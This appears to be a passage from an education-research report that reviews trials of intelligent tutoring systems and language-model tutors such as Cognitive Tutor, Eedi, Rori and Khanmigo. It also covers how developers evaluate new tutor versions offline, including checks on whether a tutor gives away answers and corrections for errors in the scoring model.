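Reviews that combine many studies often give much higher averages. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn (2011) found an effect of 0.76 SD for software that responds to each step of a pupil's work, almost the same as the 0.79 for human tutors. Software that checks only the final answer had an effect of 0.31. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014) combined 107 comparisons and found an advantage of 0.42 over ordinary teacher-led classes.

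Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, explain much of the gap between these averages and the results of the large trials. The median effect in their 50 evaluations was 0.66 SD, but the average was 0.73 on tests written by the researchers or teachers and 0.13 on standardized tests. Oreopoulos and Low put the effect of earlier mathematics software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD and describe Kulik and Fletcher's average as comparable, but only the standardized-test average is.

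Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) combined studies of intelligent tutoring systems in school mathematics and found an average effect size between 0.01 and 0.09, depending on the method of analysis. School studies usually compare the software with a full course taught by a teacher, and many run for a year, so this lower figure is the better guide for a district.

Differences between tests alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose a tutor teaches eight skills and raises a pupil's chance of answering a question on each from 50 to 65 percent. On a test with one question per skill, the average gain is 1.2 marks. If the standard deviation is 2 marks, the effect size is 0.6. If the same eight questions are part of a 32-question test that also covers skills the tutor never taught, the gain is still 1.2 marks, but the standard deviation is perhaps 6.6, so the effect size is 0.18. Both figures are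 correct, but the larger one measures whether pupils learned what the tutor taught, and the smaller one whether they improved at mathematics as a school tests it.

Overlap between a product and its test may not explain the whole gap. Sales and colleagues found no evidence that ASSISTments helped more on the TerraNova questions closest to pupils' work in the tutor. But they relied on one staff member to match questions to curriculum standards, and the matches may have been too coarse to reveal such a pattern.

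An independent test also doesn't make up for a weak comparison group. Zearn's own studies used assessments from Texas and Nebraska and i-Ready, a commercial test, and reported effects between 0.27 and 0.40. They compared pupils who met Zearn's usage goals with similar pupils who had access but didn't. Pane, Doss and colleagues consider these estimates too high, because regular users differ from other pupils. A district that sees an effect above about 0.3 should ask who wrote the test and how the developer chose the comparison group.

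### The second-year pattern

RAND's trial is the best-known case of a tutor that worked only in the second year. A common explanation is that teachers need a year to learn how to use the product. The federal study tested this idea, with mixed results, by following 115 teachers in software and comparison classrooms into a second year with new pupils.

| Product and pupils | First-year effect | Second-year effect | Typical time on the software per pupil |
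|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor, high schools (RAND) | −0.10 SD | 0.22 SD | Fell from 33 to 24 hours |
| Algebra products (federal study) | Lower | Significantly higher | Rose from 22 to 24 hours |
| Sixth-grade mathematics (federal study) | Negative | Significantly more negative | Fell from 14 to 11 hours |
| Fourth-grade reading (federal study) | Not significantly different between years | Not significantly different between years | Rose from 12 to 16 hours |
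| First-grade reading (federal study) | Not significantly different between years | Not significantly different between years | Fell from 43 to 20 hours |

The hours for Cognitive Tutor are medians from 18 schools with good usage records, and the other figures are averages. Time on the software doesn't explain the pattern. In RAND's trial, pupils used the software less in the year it worked, and Campuzano and colleagues found no significant relationship between changes in use and changes in effect. They also had no classroom observations in the second year, so they couldn't say what the teachers did differently.

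RAND's researchers had a tentative explanation, which Fisher (2013) discusses. Teachers may have followed the course closely in the first year, then brought back some of their traditional methods alongside it in the second. The usage records are consistent with that. Israni and colleagues found that several schools asked for customised versions of the course in the second year, and that teachers moved pupils out of unfinished sections more often, in about 2 percent of cases, up from 1 percent. But the change in teaching coincided with the other changes, so the trial can't show that it caused the gain.

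Eedi, an English company whose platform uses multiple-choice questions to identify pupils' misconceptions, reports a similar delay. Its trial began in 2023 with about 3,450 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 20 schools. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports no clear difference after six months, then effects of 0.17 SD at 12 months, 0.46 at 18 and about 0.3 at 24. The comparison was demanding because most of the other schools already used a rival platform. Unlike the American trials, this one followed the same pupils throughout, so the later effects reflect both teachers' experience and pupils' own two years of practice.

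Eedi says that only nine schools remained at 24 months, after 81 percent of the comparison schools and 62.5 percent of the Eedi schools had left. Those percentages fit 16 schools in each group at the outset, with three comparison schools and six Eedi schools left at the end. An outside analysis found that the remaining groups had been similar at the start of the trial, but with three comparison schools, one unusual mathematics department could shift the result. Eedi has also reported two different results for the first year, 0.15 with p < 0.001 in one account and 0.17 with p = 0.053 in a later one. An analysis that ignored how pupils are grouped in schools could produce the lower p-value, but Eedi doesn't explain the difference.

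If teachers need a year to learn to use a tutor well, a short trial will mostly measure their first attempts. Eedi makes this point about its own study, which would have shown no benefit if it had ended after six months. But a frequently updated tutor may have changed by the time teachers know it well.

### How fixed the products were

The older products changed too, though slowly. In the federal study's reference list, seven of the ten products have a version or series number, such as Larson's Pre-Algebra 2.1. The Waterford reading programme has "Version 3.x", which could mean several releases, and Cognitive Tutor has no number.

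Israni and colleagues found that new software releases had produced three closely related variants of the standard algebra course in RAND's trial. The 2008 release, for example, split the unit on measurement conversion into two. The schools' customised versions altered the course much more, by reordering topics and leaving some out, and most were used by only one school. Texas schools moved almost entirely to customised versions in the second year. RAND's second-year result is therefore an average over several courses, and the software company's updates probably accounted for the smallest differences among them.

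Publication took longer than the software's release cycle in several cases.

| Product | Last pupils tested | Results public | What had happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten products in the federal study | Spring 2006 | Early 2009 | Publishers still had pages for all ten in November 2008 |
| Cognitive Tutor | 2010 | March 2013 | Carnegie Learning was already supplying MATHia |
| ASSISTments | 2014 | 2016 | Still in use, with a second trial from 2018 |
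| Maths-Whizz | Summer 2025 | June 2026 | Still on sale |

Carnegie Learning provides the clearest example of a company still citing a trial after updating the software that was tested. Sales and colleagues describe its MATHia software as an updated version of Cognitive Tutor. Two districts used MATHia in their middle schools in 2011–12 (West Virginia Department of Education, 2018), more than a year before *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane, Griffin and colleagues, 2013) reported the results of RAND's trial. Carnegie Learning's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) still cites that trial in support of the company's current courses, which it says meet Tier 1.

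Federal reviewers have changed their rating of the trial. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) lists a December 2025 review that gave it the lowest rating, because the groups of schools had not been shown to be equivalent, and a May 2026 review that gave it the highest. The May review covers grades 8 to 12 together and reports no significant difference in either year, whereas RAND analysed high schools separately and found a significant gain. So a buyer can find both a Tier 1 claim and a federal review with no significant result for the same trial, more than 15 years after the last pupils took part.

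### Teaching design or implementation

Developers who cite old trials assume that the effect comes from the teaching design and will therefore persist in new editions. Some evidence supports this. Products from different companies, released over two decades, mostly had effects between zero and 0.2 SD on independent tests, which suggests that a new edition of the same kind of product would also fall in that range.

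Sales and colleagues used data from RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor to estimate its effect separately for each of the 32 questions on the final test. In high schools, the questions where it helped most in the first year tended to be those where it helped most in the second (a correlation of 0.69), and the second-year effect was higher on every question. We would expect this if the course content determined which topics pupils gained on and something else determined how much they gained overall. However, the course also included a textbook and classroom lessons, so the stable pattern may not come from the software.

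The evidence on mastery learning, the central idea of the design, is less favourable. Pupils followed the intended sequence less closely in the year when the course worked. An earlier analysis of the same trial suggested that pupils who were more likely to master their sections may have gained less from the course than others. But Israni and colleagues estimate that moving pupils on before they had mastered a section probably lowered their scores, and that the effect varied widely between classrooms.

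Eedi argues that implementation explains most of the differences between trials of its own products. Its second trial, which lasted one year, found an effect of 0.10 (interval −0.04 to 0.24). Eedi attributes the weaker result to schools that were reluctant to use digital platforms and to the 66 percent of teachers who used the product only for homework. These reasons are plausible, and in an earlier Education Endowment Foundation trial of Eedi, teachers also used the product less than planned, setting about 25 quizzes in Year 10 instead of about 80. But the two-year trial's interval at 12 months was 0.00 to 0.34, which overlaps most of the one-year trial's interval, so there may be no difference between the two trials to explain. Developers also tend to look for implementation problems mainly after disappointing results.

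The change in RAND's results between years is harder to attribute to chance, since Sales and colleagues found it highly significant in high schools. The software had only minor releases in that period, so the schools' own changes to the course and its teaching are the more likely cause. The older trials therefore support expecting a modest effect, around 0.1 SD, from any new edition of a similar design, but they don't support using a product's best year as a forecast. They also give a buyer reason to ask how a school will use the product before asking which release it will get.

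Eedi's two-year trial covered its platform for lessons and homework, not Eedi Tutor, its AI tutor. Eedi nevertheless says the resulting certificate validates its "diagnostic engine", which identifies misconceptions and also powers the AI tutor. The trial compared schools with and without the whole platform, including the reports that teachers used to plan lessons, so it could not measure the effect of the engine alone. If teachers' use of those reports made the difference, as Eedi says of its one-year trial, an AI tutor that talks directly to pupils may not have the same benefit.

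## What trials of language-model tutors have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested language-model tutors in trials lasting from two lessons to two years. The results range from a loss of about 0.2 SD to gains of 0.36 SD or more. The large gains all come from short trials. The longest trial, of Khanmigo in Tennessee, found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year, about the same as those from earlier mathematics software that didn't converse with students.

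### One model, two sets of instructions

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial of two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one from the practice. Only the practice differed between groups. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with textbooks and notes, a plain chatbot on a laptop, or a guided one.

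The two chatbots looked identical on screen. The plain version's instructions gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to act as a tutor and follow the pupil's instructions carefully. Pupils most often typed "What is the answer?", and the plain version typically replied with a solution. The guided version's instructions told GPT-4 to ask for the pupil's working first, to give only as much help as needed, and never to give the full solution. They also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. For a problem that asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the guided instructions included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and suggested starting with what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

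| Group | Practice score, with any tutor (%) | Exam score, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided GPT-4 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain version lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.35). The guided version left them almost unchanged (−0.01 SD, interval −0.11 to 0.08). This trial shows only that the guided version avoided the harm, although people often cite it as proof that a guided chatbot helps pupils learn. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guided one thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A district that relies on pupils' opinions could misjudge a tutor in the same ways.

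Bastani and colleagues investigated why the plain version did harm. It was often wrong, giving the right answer 51 percent of the time when they asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But these errors don't seem to have caused the harm, because pupils did no worse on exam problems whose practice versions it had got wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers concluded that pupils were copying answers instead of working through the problems. The guided version's instructions added both an answer key and a rule against giving solutions, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

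### Short trials with large gains

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial with 194 undergraduates in autumn 2023, led by the physics lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller. In the first week, half the students worked in groups with an instructor in a normal class, while the other half learned the same topic at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped in the second week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The researchers reported that students gained about twice as much from the tutor as from the class, which implies a starting score of about 2.8.

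The comparison was demanding, because the class already used a well-tested form of active teaching. But the trial covered only two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and students took the test straight after each one. The tutor was also unusually well prepared. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that its developers wrote separate instructions for each lesson, supplied all the correct solutions, and told it to keep replies to a few sentences and reveal one step at a time. A school that buys a general tutor would get something similar only if somebody did the same work for its own lessons.

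*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial, in ordinary schools in Ghana, of Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Rising Academies, the school network that developed Rori, ran the 11 schools in the trial. From February to August 2023, pupils in five randomly chosen schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods, and pupils in the other six did not. Scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 marks with Rori and 2.1 without it, an effect of 0.36 SD.

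Rori is more like the older software than like Khanmigo. Pupils work through more than 500 short lessons, and a pupil who struggles gets a hint and then a worked solution. Language models mainly help the software understand what pupils type. Pupils in the trial also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, so the trial measured the combined effect of Rori and the added time.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned schools but analysed the results as if they had assigned individual pupils. Pupils in the same school share teachers and conditions, so each additional one adds less information than a pupil from another school would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. Here m is about 43. If ρ were 0.1, the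 variance would be about five times as large and the standard error 2.3 times as large. The gap of three marks would then be about 2.2 standard errors instead of 4.9, and with only 11 schools it would need to be about 2.3 to be significant. The Rori group also lost 30 percent of its pupils before the final test, compared with 20 percent in the other group.

### Tutors with a person in between

A Stanford team developed Tutor CoPilot, which gives suggestions to human tutors instead of talking to pupils. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes a two-month American trial with 874 tutors and 1,787 pupils in grades 3 to 8. When a tutor asked for help, GPT-4 drafted three replies, each using a different strategy, and the tutor could edit or regenerate them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Tutor CoPilot raised pupils' mastery of topics by four percentage points, and pupils of the least experienced tutors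 gained most.

Google and Eedi tested a similar arrangement with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that they randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked.

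| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on the second try (%) | Any later question in the unit right (%) | First question of the next unit right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 94.9 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0 | 95.4 | 66.2 |

The last column comes closest to measuring learning, because pupils answered that question on a new topic without help. On that question, LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Its lead over the written hints was larger and much more certain. The trial can't show the effect of months of tutoring by either LearnLM or a human, because the same pupil could have one in one chat and the other in the next.

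The supervising tutors sent 74 percent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. Their most common reason for editing, in 44 percent of cases, was to change the pace so that the questioning didn't frustrate the pupil. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so LearnLM would probably have been accurate without supervision, but it might have frustrated more pupils. The trial doesn't show what would have happened without supervision.

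In a Brookings Institution commentary, *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) reviewed four trials from Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States and found substantial learning gains in all of them. In three of the four, people worked alongside the software. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the earlier trials mostly measured what happens once a tutoring conversation is under way. Those trials leave open what happens when a school makes a tutor available and pupils decide whether to talk to it, which is the arrangement most schools buy.

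### Two years of Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low tested that situation in a two-year trial in Hamilton County's middle schools, which hold daily mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for pupils who are behind. In each of 18 schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The trial had 53 grade groups, 28 with the programme and 25 without. The comparison grades continued their usual remedial work, which included other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

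All pupils took MAP, a commercial test, at the end of each term. The analysis covers five terms and 6,902 results, each from one pupil in one term. It estimates

end-of-term score = β × (1 if the grade has Khanmigo, otherwise 0) + γ × (start-of-term score) + school, grade and term effects,

where β is the effect of the programme on growth within a term.

Pupils leave remedial programmes when they improve, which complicates this kind of trial. If Khanmigo worked, more pupils would improve and leave, and comparing only those who remained would make it look worse. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept pupils in the analysis after they left. By the last term, 40 percent of the pupils in the analysis were no longer in the programme, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

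| Estimate | Effect (SD) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Per term, all five terms | 0.040 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| First school year | 0.020 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Second school year | 0.084 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Per school year, both years combined | 0.062 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

The preregistered per-term effect is just significant by the standard method (p = 0.039) but not quite significant by a method better suited to so few groups (p = 0.051), so an official could defend either decision about whether the trial earns an ESSA tier. Adjusting the second-year result for pupils who had left gives an effect of 0.14 SD for those who took part all year. This may be too high, because the adjustment assumes that the programme has no effect on pupils after they leave.

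As in RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor, the gain came in the second year. Unlike in that trial, pupils practised more that year, averaging 10.8 hours, up from 5.7. But the two years' effects don't differ significantly (p = 0.61), so the difference could be due to chance. Results on the state's own test, which the researchers registered as an equally important outcome, are still to come. They will be a useful check because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each pupil's exercises, and this could make practice fit MAP unusually well. It doesn't use state test scores this way.

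### Practice or conversation

The trial compared Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with an alternative that included neither, so it can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the exercises. A third group using Khan Academy alone would have separated them. Oreopoulos and Low instead use earlier research on the platform without AI. In *Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World* (2026), Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, including Oreopoulos, estimated gains from differences in how much classrooms practised. They found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that most efficiently turned practice into mastered skills.

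At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD in the second year. The trial found 0.084, so practice alone could account for the whole effect. Khanmigo may still have helped. The trial's second-year estimate of 0.008 SD per hour has an interval from almost zero to about 0.016, which is consistent with a tutor that doubled the average return on practice. The trial's pupils were also behind in mathematics, and Eames and colleagues found that such pupils usually gain less per hour. Oreopoulos and Low plausibly attribute the high return to supervised sessions, but a modest contribution from the tutor would produce the same result.

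Judging by the message records, Khanmigo is unlikely to have made a large contribution. For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers matched messages to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these pupils, 96 percent sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

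| What pupils sent | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4 |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2 |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5 |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6 |
| Off-topic messages | 9.3 |

A tutor that constantly asks questions invites short answers, so the first row may not mean that pupils were disengaged. The low number of conversations suggests disengagement more strongly. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week learned more. Those who chatted more did not, once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this comparison doesn't show whether chatting affects learning.

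### The change of 29 January 2026

Oreopoulos and Low could date and examine only one change to Khanmigo, the switch to a tutor that opened by itself. They found no detectable change afterwards in three measures: the share of all sessions with a message, the share of sessions with a mistake that also had a message, and the number of messages in sessions where pupils wrote at all. They give no interval for these measures, so it is unclear how large a change they could have missed. They found no surge in their other records either. Among pupils still in the remedial programme, the number of chats per week stayed at about 2.6 through the second year, even as practice time rose.

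The researchers couldn't detect whether the change to the tutor's interface affected learning, because Khan Academy switched everyone at once and no group kept the old interface. The switch happened to fall between two terms, after winter testing ended on 23 January and before the spring term's main teaching period began on 9 February, so the two terms' results give a rough before-and-after comparison. The programme's effect was 0.021 SD in the winter and 0.074 SD in the spring, although pupils averaged 4.8 hours of practice in both terms.

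The larger estimate under the new interface is only weak evidence that the interface helped. If the two estimates are treated as independent, their difference of 0.053 has an interval of about −0.03 to 0.14. Oreopoulos and Low found no significant differences among the five terms, and say that the trial is too small to compare single terms. The spring result also includes 124 pupils who had just joined the trial and whose estimated effect, 0.32 SD, is too large to take at face value. The interface could have tripled the programme's effect or slightly reduced it, and the trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities. An 18-school trial can therefore produce a usable average over two years but almost no evidence about an update made during that time.

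### Trials published since August 2026

If pupils rarely start a conversation, a tutor could start one whenever they make a mistake. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested this with 400 paid American adults recruited online. The participants learned to write equations for fencing problems, such as 4x + 2y = 1600 for a yard with two internal fences. After each of three practice problems, they received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer, a standard explanation, a standard explanation plus an account of their own error written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, or a conversation in which Gemini asked guiding questions.

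Participants who conversed with the tutor corrected 64 percent of their errors with its help, and later scored 0.24 SD higher on questions similar to the practice problems than those who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted that the conversations would add nothing to learning. Personalised explanations showed no benefit over standard ones. The conversations took nearly twice as long, and the other groups didn't get extra problems to fill the time, so part of the gain may come from longer study. The participants were adults in a single session of about 20 minutes, and a pupil in a remedial class can ignore a tutor more easily than they could.

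Evidence from schools is thin. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in one Hamilton County class, in which some pupils had to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. Access to the tutor improved accuracy on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated. They also cite a trial of a literacy platform in which human helpers persuaded pupils to use an AI tutor more, but achievement did not improve.

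Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested the ordinary ChatGPT that students already use. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI tools and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 0.28 SD higher than the other students, and a week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead. About 30 percent of the group didn't use AI, so these figures estimate the effect of having access to it rather than of using it.

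Contractor and Reyes also sorted the students by how they used ChatGPT. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, while the gains faded for the 9 percent who mostly had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

*StudentBench* (2026), which compared 13 AI tutors with human tutoring for an American graduate admissions test, also reports gains, as do Harrison and colleagues for Medly. Few trials test whether gains last. A review by Adak, Hazra and colleagues, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), found far less evidence on how pupils do on delayed tests, or on whether they can apply what they learned to new problems, than on how well tutors teach.

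### The models behind the results

A buyer in December 2026 can't obtain most of these tutors in the form that the trials tested.

| Trial | Model | When people used it | Published | Is the model still available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Several language models, not named | February to August 2023 | February 2024 | Unclear without the names |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024; in a journal in 2025 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025 |
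| Kestin and Miller, Harvard | An OpenAI GPT model | Autumn 2023 | 2024; in a journal in 2025 | Unclear without the exact model |
| Tutor CoPilot, United States | GPT-4 | Two months, no later than 2024 | October 2024 | As for the Turkish trial |
| Google and Eedi, United Kingdom | LearnLM, fine-tuned from Gemini 2.0 Flash | May to June 2025 | December 2025 | Google built the connection for the trial and now recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro |
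| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Not named | Autumn 2024 to spring 2026 | August 2026 | Khanmigo is on sale, with a new interface |
| Contractor and Reyes, United States | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Two sessions, a week apart | 2026 | Gone from ChatGPT; OpenAI shuts it down for developers in January 2027 |
| Asher and colleagues, United States | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | November 2026 | Probably, since the trial is recent |

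The Khanmigo results came out about three months after the last pupils took their tests, much sooner than RAND's results for Cognitive Tutor. Most of the remaining delay was the length of the trial.

The journal version of the Turkish trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in 2025, when many people had moved on from GPT-4, the model it tested, to newer ones. It is still widely cited, which is more reasonable if its results depend on how pupils behave than if they depend on GPT-4's errors.

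### What carries over to another version

The model a tutor uses, whether GPT-4 or a newer one, is a poor guide to how the tutor affects pupils. In a trial in Turkey, GPT-4 did harm with one set of instructions and none with another. A developer who rewrites the instructions but keeps the model could therefore change the results more than one who replaces the model but keeps the instructions.

A tutor's effect can depend on the pupils' task as well as on its configuration. Plain GPT-4 lowered the Turkish pupils' exam scores, while ChatGPT with GPT-4o, also free to give answers, raised the American undergraduates' test scores. GPT-4o was a better model, but the tasks also differed. The undergraduates had a topic to read about and mostly asked for explanations, whereas the pupils had graded problems to solve and mostly asked for answers. A district should give more weight to a trial whose pupils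 did the same kind of work as its own pupils than to one that used the same chatbot.

The Turkish data give a rough forecast for a more accurate model. Bastani and colleagues estimated the plain version's effect separately from the effect of its error rate on each problem. For a problem it never got wrong, practice scores would rise by about 36 percentage points, almost as much as with the guided version. Exam scores would change by about −3.5 points, with an interval from −9 to 2. Students using a newer model that rarely makes mistakes would therefore do much better in practice, but their exam scores might or might not fall. A developer that measures only practice scores would report a large improvement either way.

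Holding back answers and leading learners through the steps has worked across different models. The Harvard tutor, LearnLM and Asher and colleagues' tutor all did this, and all three did well against their main comparison. They ran on models from two companies, released over several years. Khanmigo followed the same approach but had a small effect, and guided GPT-4 had none on the exam. The difference seems to lie mainly in what made learners take part. In the Harvard trial the tutor delivered the lesson, and on Eedi's platform and in Asher and colleagues' trial the conversation started automatically after a mistake. In Tennessee pupils had to choose to use the tutor, and opening the chat window for them in January made no noticeable difference.

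A model update seems less likely to change how much pupils use a tutor than to change the quality of its replies. In Oreopoulos and Low's records, pupils had a conversation with the tutor in roughly one in six sessions with a mistake, and a buyer can use this as a starting figure for any optional tutor in a remedial class. A developer who says that a new version does better should be able to show that pupils use it more often, and the software already keeps the records needed to check this.

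It is harder to check whether the quality of the replies carries over to a newer model, because trial reports differ in what they disclose. Bastani and colleagues, Asher and colleagues, and Google and Eedi all published the instructions they gave their models, so another team could run the same tutor on a newer model and compare its replies. Oreopoulos and Low describe how Khanmigo behaved, but not its instructions or its model. A district that wants to know how far this year's Khanmigo differs from the version used in Tennessee would have to ask Khan Academy.

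## Testing a version before pupils use it

Developers can test a new version of a tutor on stored cases the same day they change it, without involving pupils, whereas a trial might take two years. They call this offline evaluation. A typical case contains a conversation up to the pupil's latest message, the exercise and its correct answer. The new version writes the next reply, and a program, a person or a second language model scores it.

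### What to check

| Check | Example of a stored case | How to score the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A pupil asks whether 3x = 15 follows from 3x + 5 = 20 | An algebra program if there is one right answer, otherwise a second language model |
| Giving away answers | A pupil asks for the answer three times in a row | A second language model, with experts checking a sample |
| Response to wrong reasoning | A pupil cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | A teacher, or a second language model |
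| Reading level | Any case from a course for ten-year-olds | A formula |
| Safety | A pupil mentions self-harm during a fractions exercise | A program for whether an alert went out, a person for the wording |
| Speed | Any case | A timer for the first words and for the full reply |

A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer for the wrong reason, and a tutor that checks only the answer will praise the mistake. A tutor that is told what a pupil has misunderstood may still not use the information. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models as tutors for simulated pupils. The success rate barely changed whether the tutor was told the pupil's actual misconception or a wrong one. A developer can test for this with pairs of cases in which two pupils get the same sum wrong for different reasons, where the tutor's replies should differ.

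A test set also needs to include correct answers from pupils. When the five models were given more of the conversation, they marked 80 percent of answers as wrong on average, up from 56 percent. This looked like an improvement on test sets made up entirely of mistakes, but all five models did worse on a set where three quarters of the answers were correct.

For reading level, Khan Academy uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a text suits:

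grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The readability formula gives "What is 30 times 40?" a score of about 3 and "Determine the product of the two multiplicands before proceeding" a score of 11.5, though the two mean much the same thing. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a short sentence containing a confusing equation will pass.

Students in *StudentBench* sent more messages to faster tutors, with the median reply taking between 1.9 and 31 seconds depending on the model. In the maths sessions, faster replies went with more messages even after controlling for which tutor a student had. An update to a slower model could therefore reduce engagement even if its replies are better.

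### Khan Academy's procedure

Udeshi and colleagues built a set of cases to test whether Khanmigo gives away final answers. They took a random sample of Khanmigo's replies to pupils and used a second language model to flag any that gave the answer away. Experts then read the flagged replies, and the team kept those where an expert agreed, which left 63 cases. Each includes the conversation and the information Khanmigo had at the time, such as the question and its correct answer. A version passes a case if its new reply doesn't give the answer away.

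To test a change, a developer writes a short file listing the cases, the versions to compare and the scoring rules. The versions may differ only in the name of the model, or in whole steps of the process. The software runs every version on every case, so two versions and 63 cases produce 126 replies, then totals each version's scores. Some scoring needs no judgement. For example, another of Khan Academy's sets contains 794 requests that pupils typed into its homework-help feature, and the program checks whether each version sorted each request into the right category.

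The developer should run the old version again, even though it failed all 63 cases once. Replies vary from run to run, so the old version will probably pass some of the cases the second time. A developer that assumed it would fail all 63 again would mistake some of this random variation for improvement in the new version.

Someone at Khan Academy also reads a selection of the new replies. If they look acceptable, the organisation tries the version in a live experiment with pupils. It used to use stored cases to improve the tutor as well, but now uses them mainly to catch obvious faults. Its sets have only around 100 cases, and versions soon passed more than 80 percent of them. If a version passes 85 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its pass rate is about 77 to 91 percent, which is too wide to detect a small further gain. The sets also go out of date as pupils' behaviour changes,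 and staff have to remove personal information from every new case.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, addresses the problem of ageing sets by testing each update on a fixed set and a fresh one. It also recommends counting the cases in which the outcome changed:

D = (cases where the old and new versions differ in outcome) / (all cases).

Suppose the old and new versions each fail 10 of 200 cases, with no failures in common. The totals are identical, but D, the share of cases whose outcome changed, is 20/200, or 10 percent, and the developer has ten new failures to read. A high D isn't bad in itself, since an update may change outcomes for the better. D doesn't count changes to a reply's content that leave its outcome the same.

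### What zero failures can show

Suppose a new version gives away none of the 63 answers. If its true rate of giving away answers on cases like these were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)^63. That chance is 5 percent when r is 4.6 percent, so 4.6 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Lowering the bound below 1 percent would take about 300 cases without a failure.

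The bound applies only to hard cases like the ones in the set. Khanmigo had already given the answer away in all of them, so it probably does so less often in ordinary conversations. However, the set may also leave out some kinds of failure. Experts saw a reply only if the second language model had flagged it, and that model misses 29 percent of the replies that give away an answer. If it consistently misses one kind, such as hints that leave nothing to work out, the set contains no examples of that kind.

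Tests need separate cases in which pupils press for answers. Adak and colleagues distinguish between tutors that reveal answers as a form of help and tutors that reveal them when a pupil keeps pressing. A version that avoids one problem may still have the other.

### Correcting for the scoring model's errors

Khan Academy compared the second language model, the scoring model, with its experts. The scoring model wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable replies (false positives) and misses 29 percent of replies that give the answer away (false negatives). If the true failure rate is θ, then

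flagged rate = (1 − 0.29) × θ + 0.03 × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.29).

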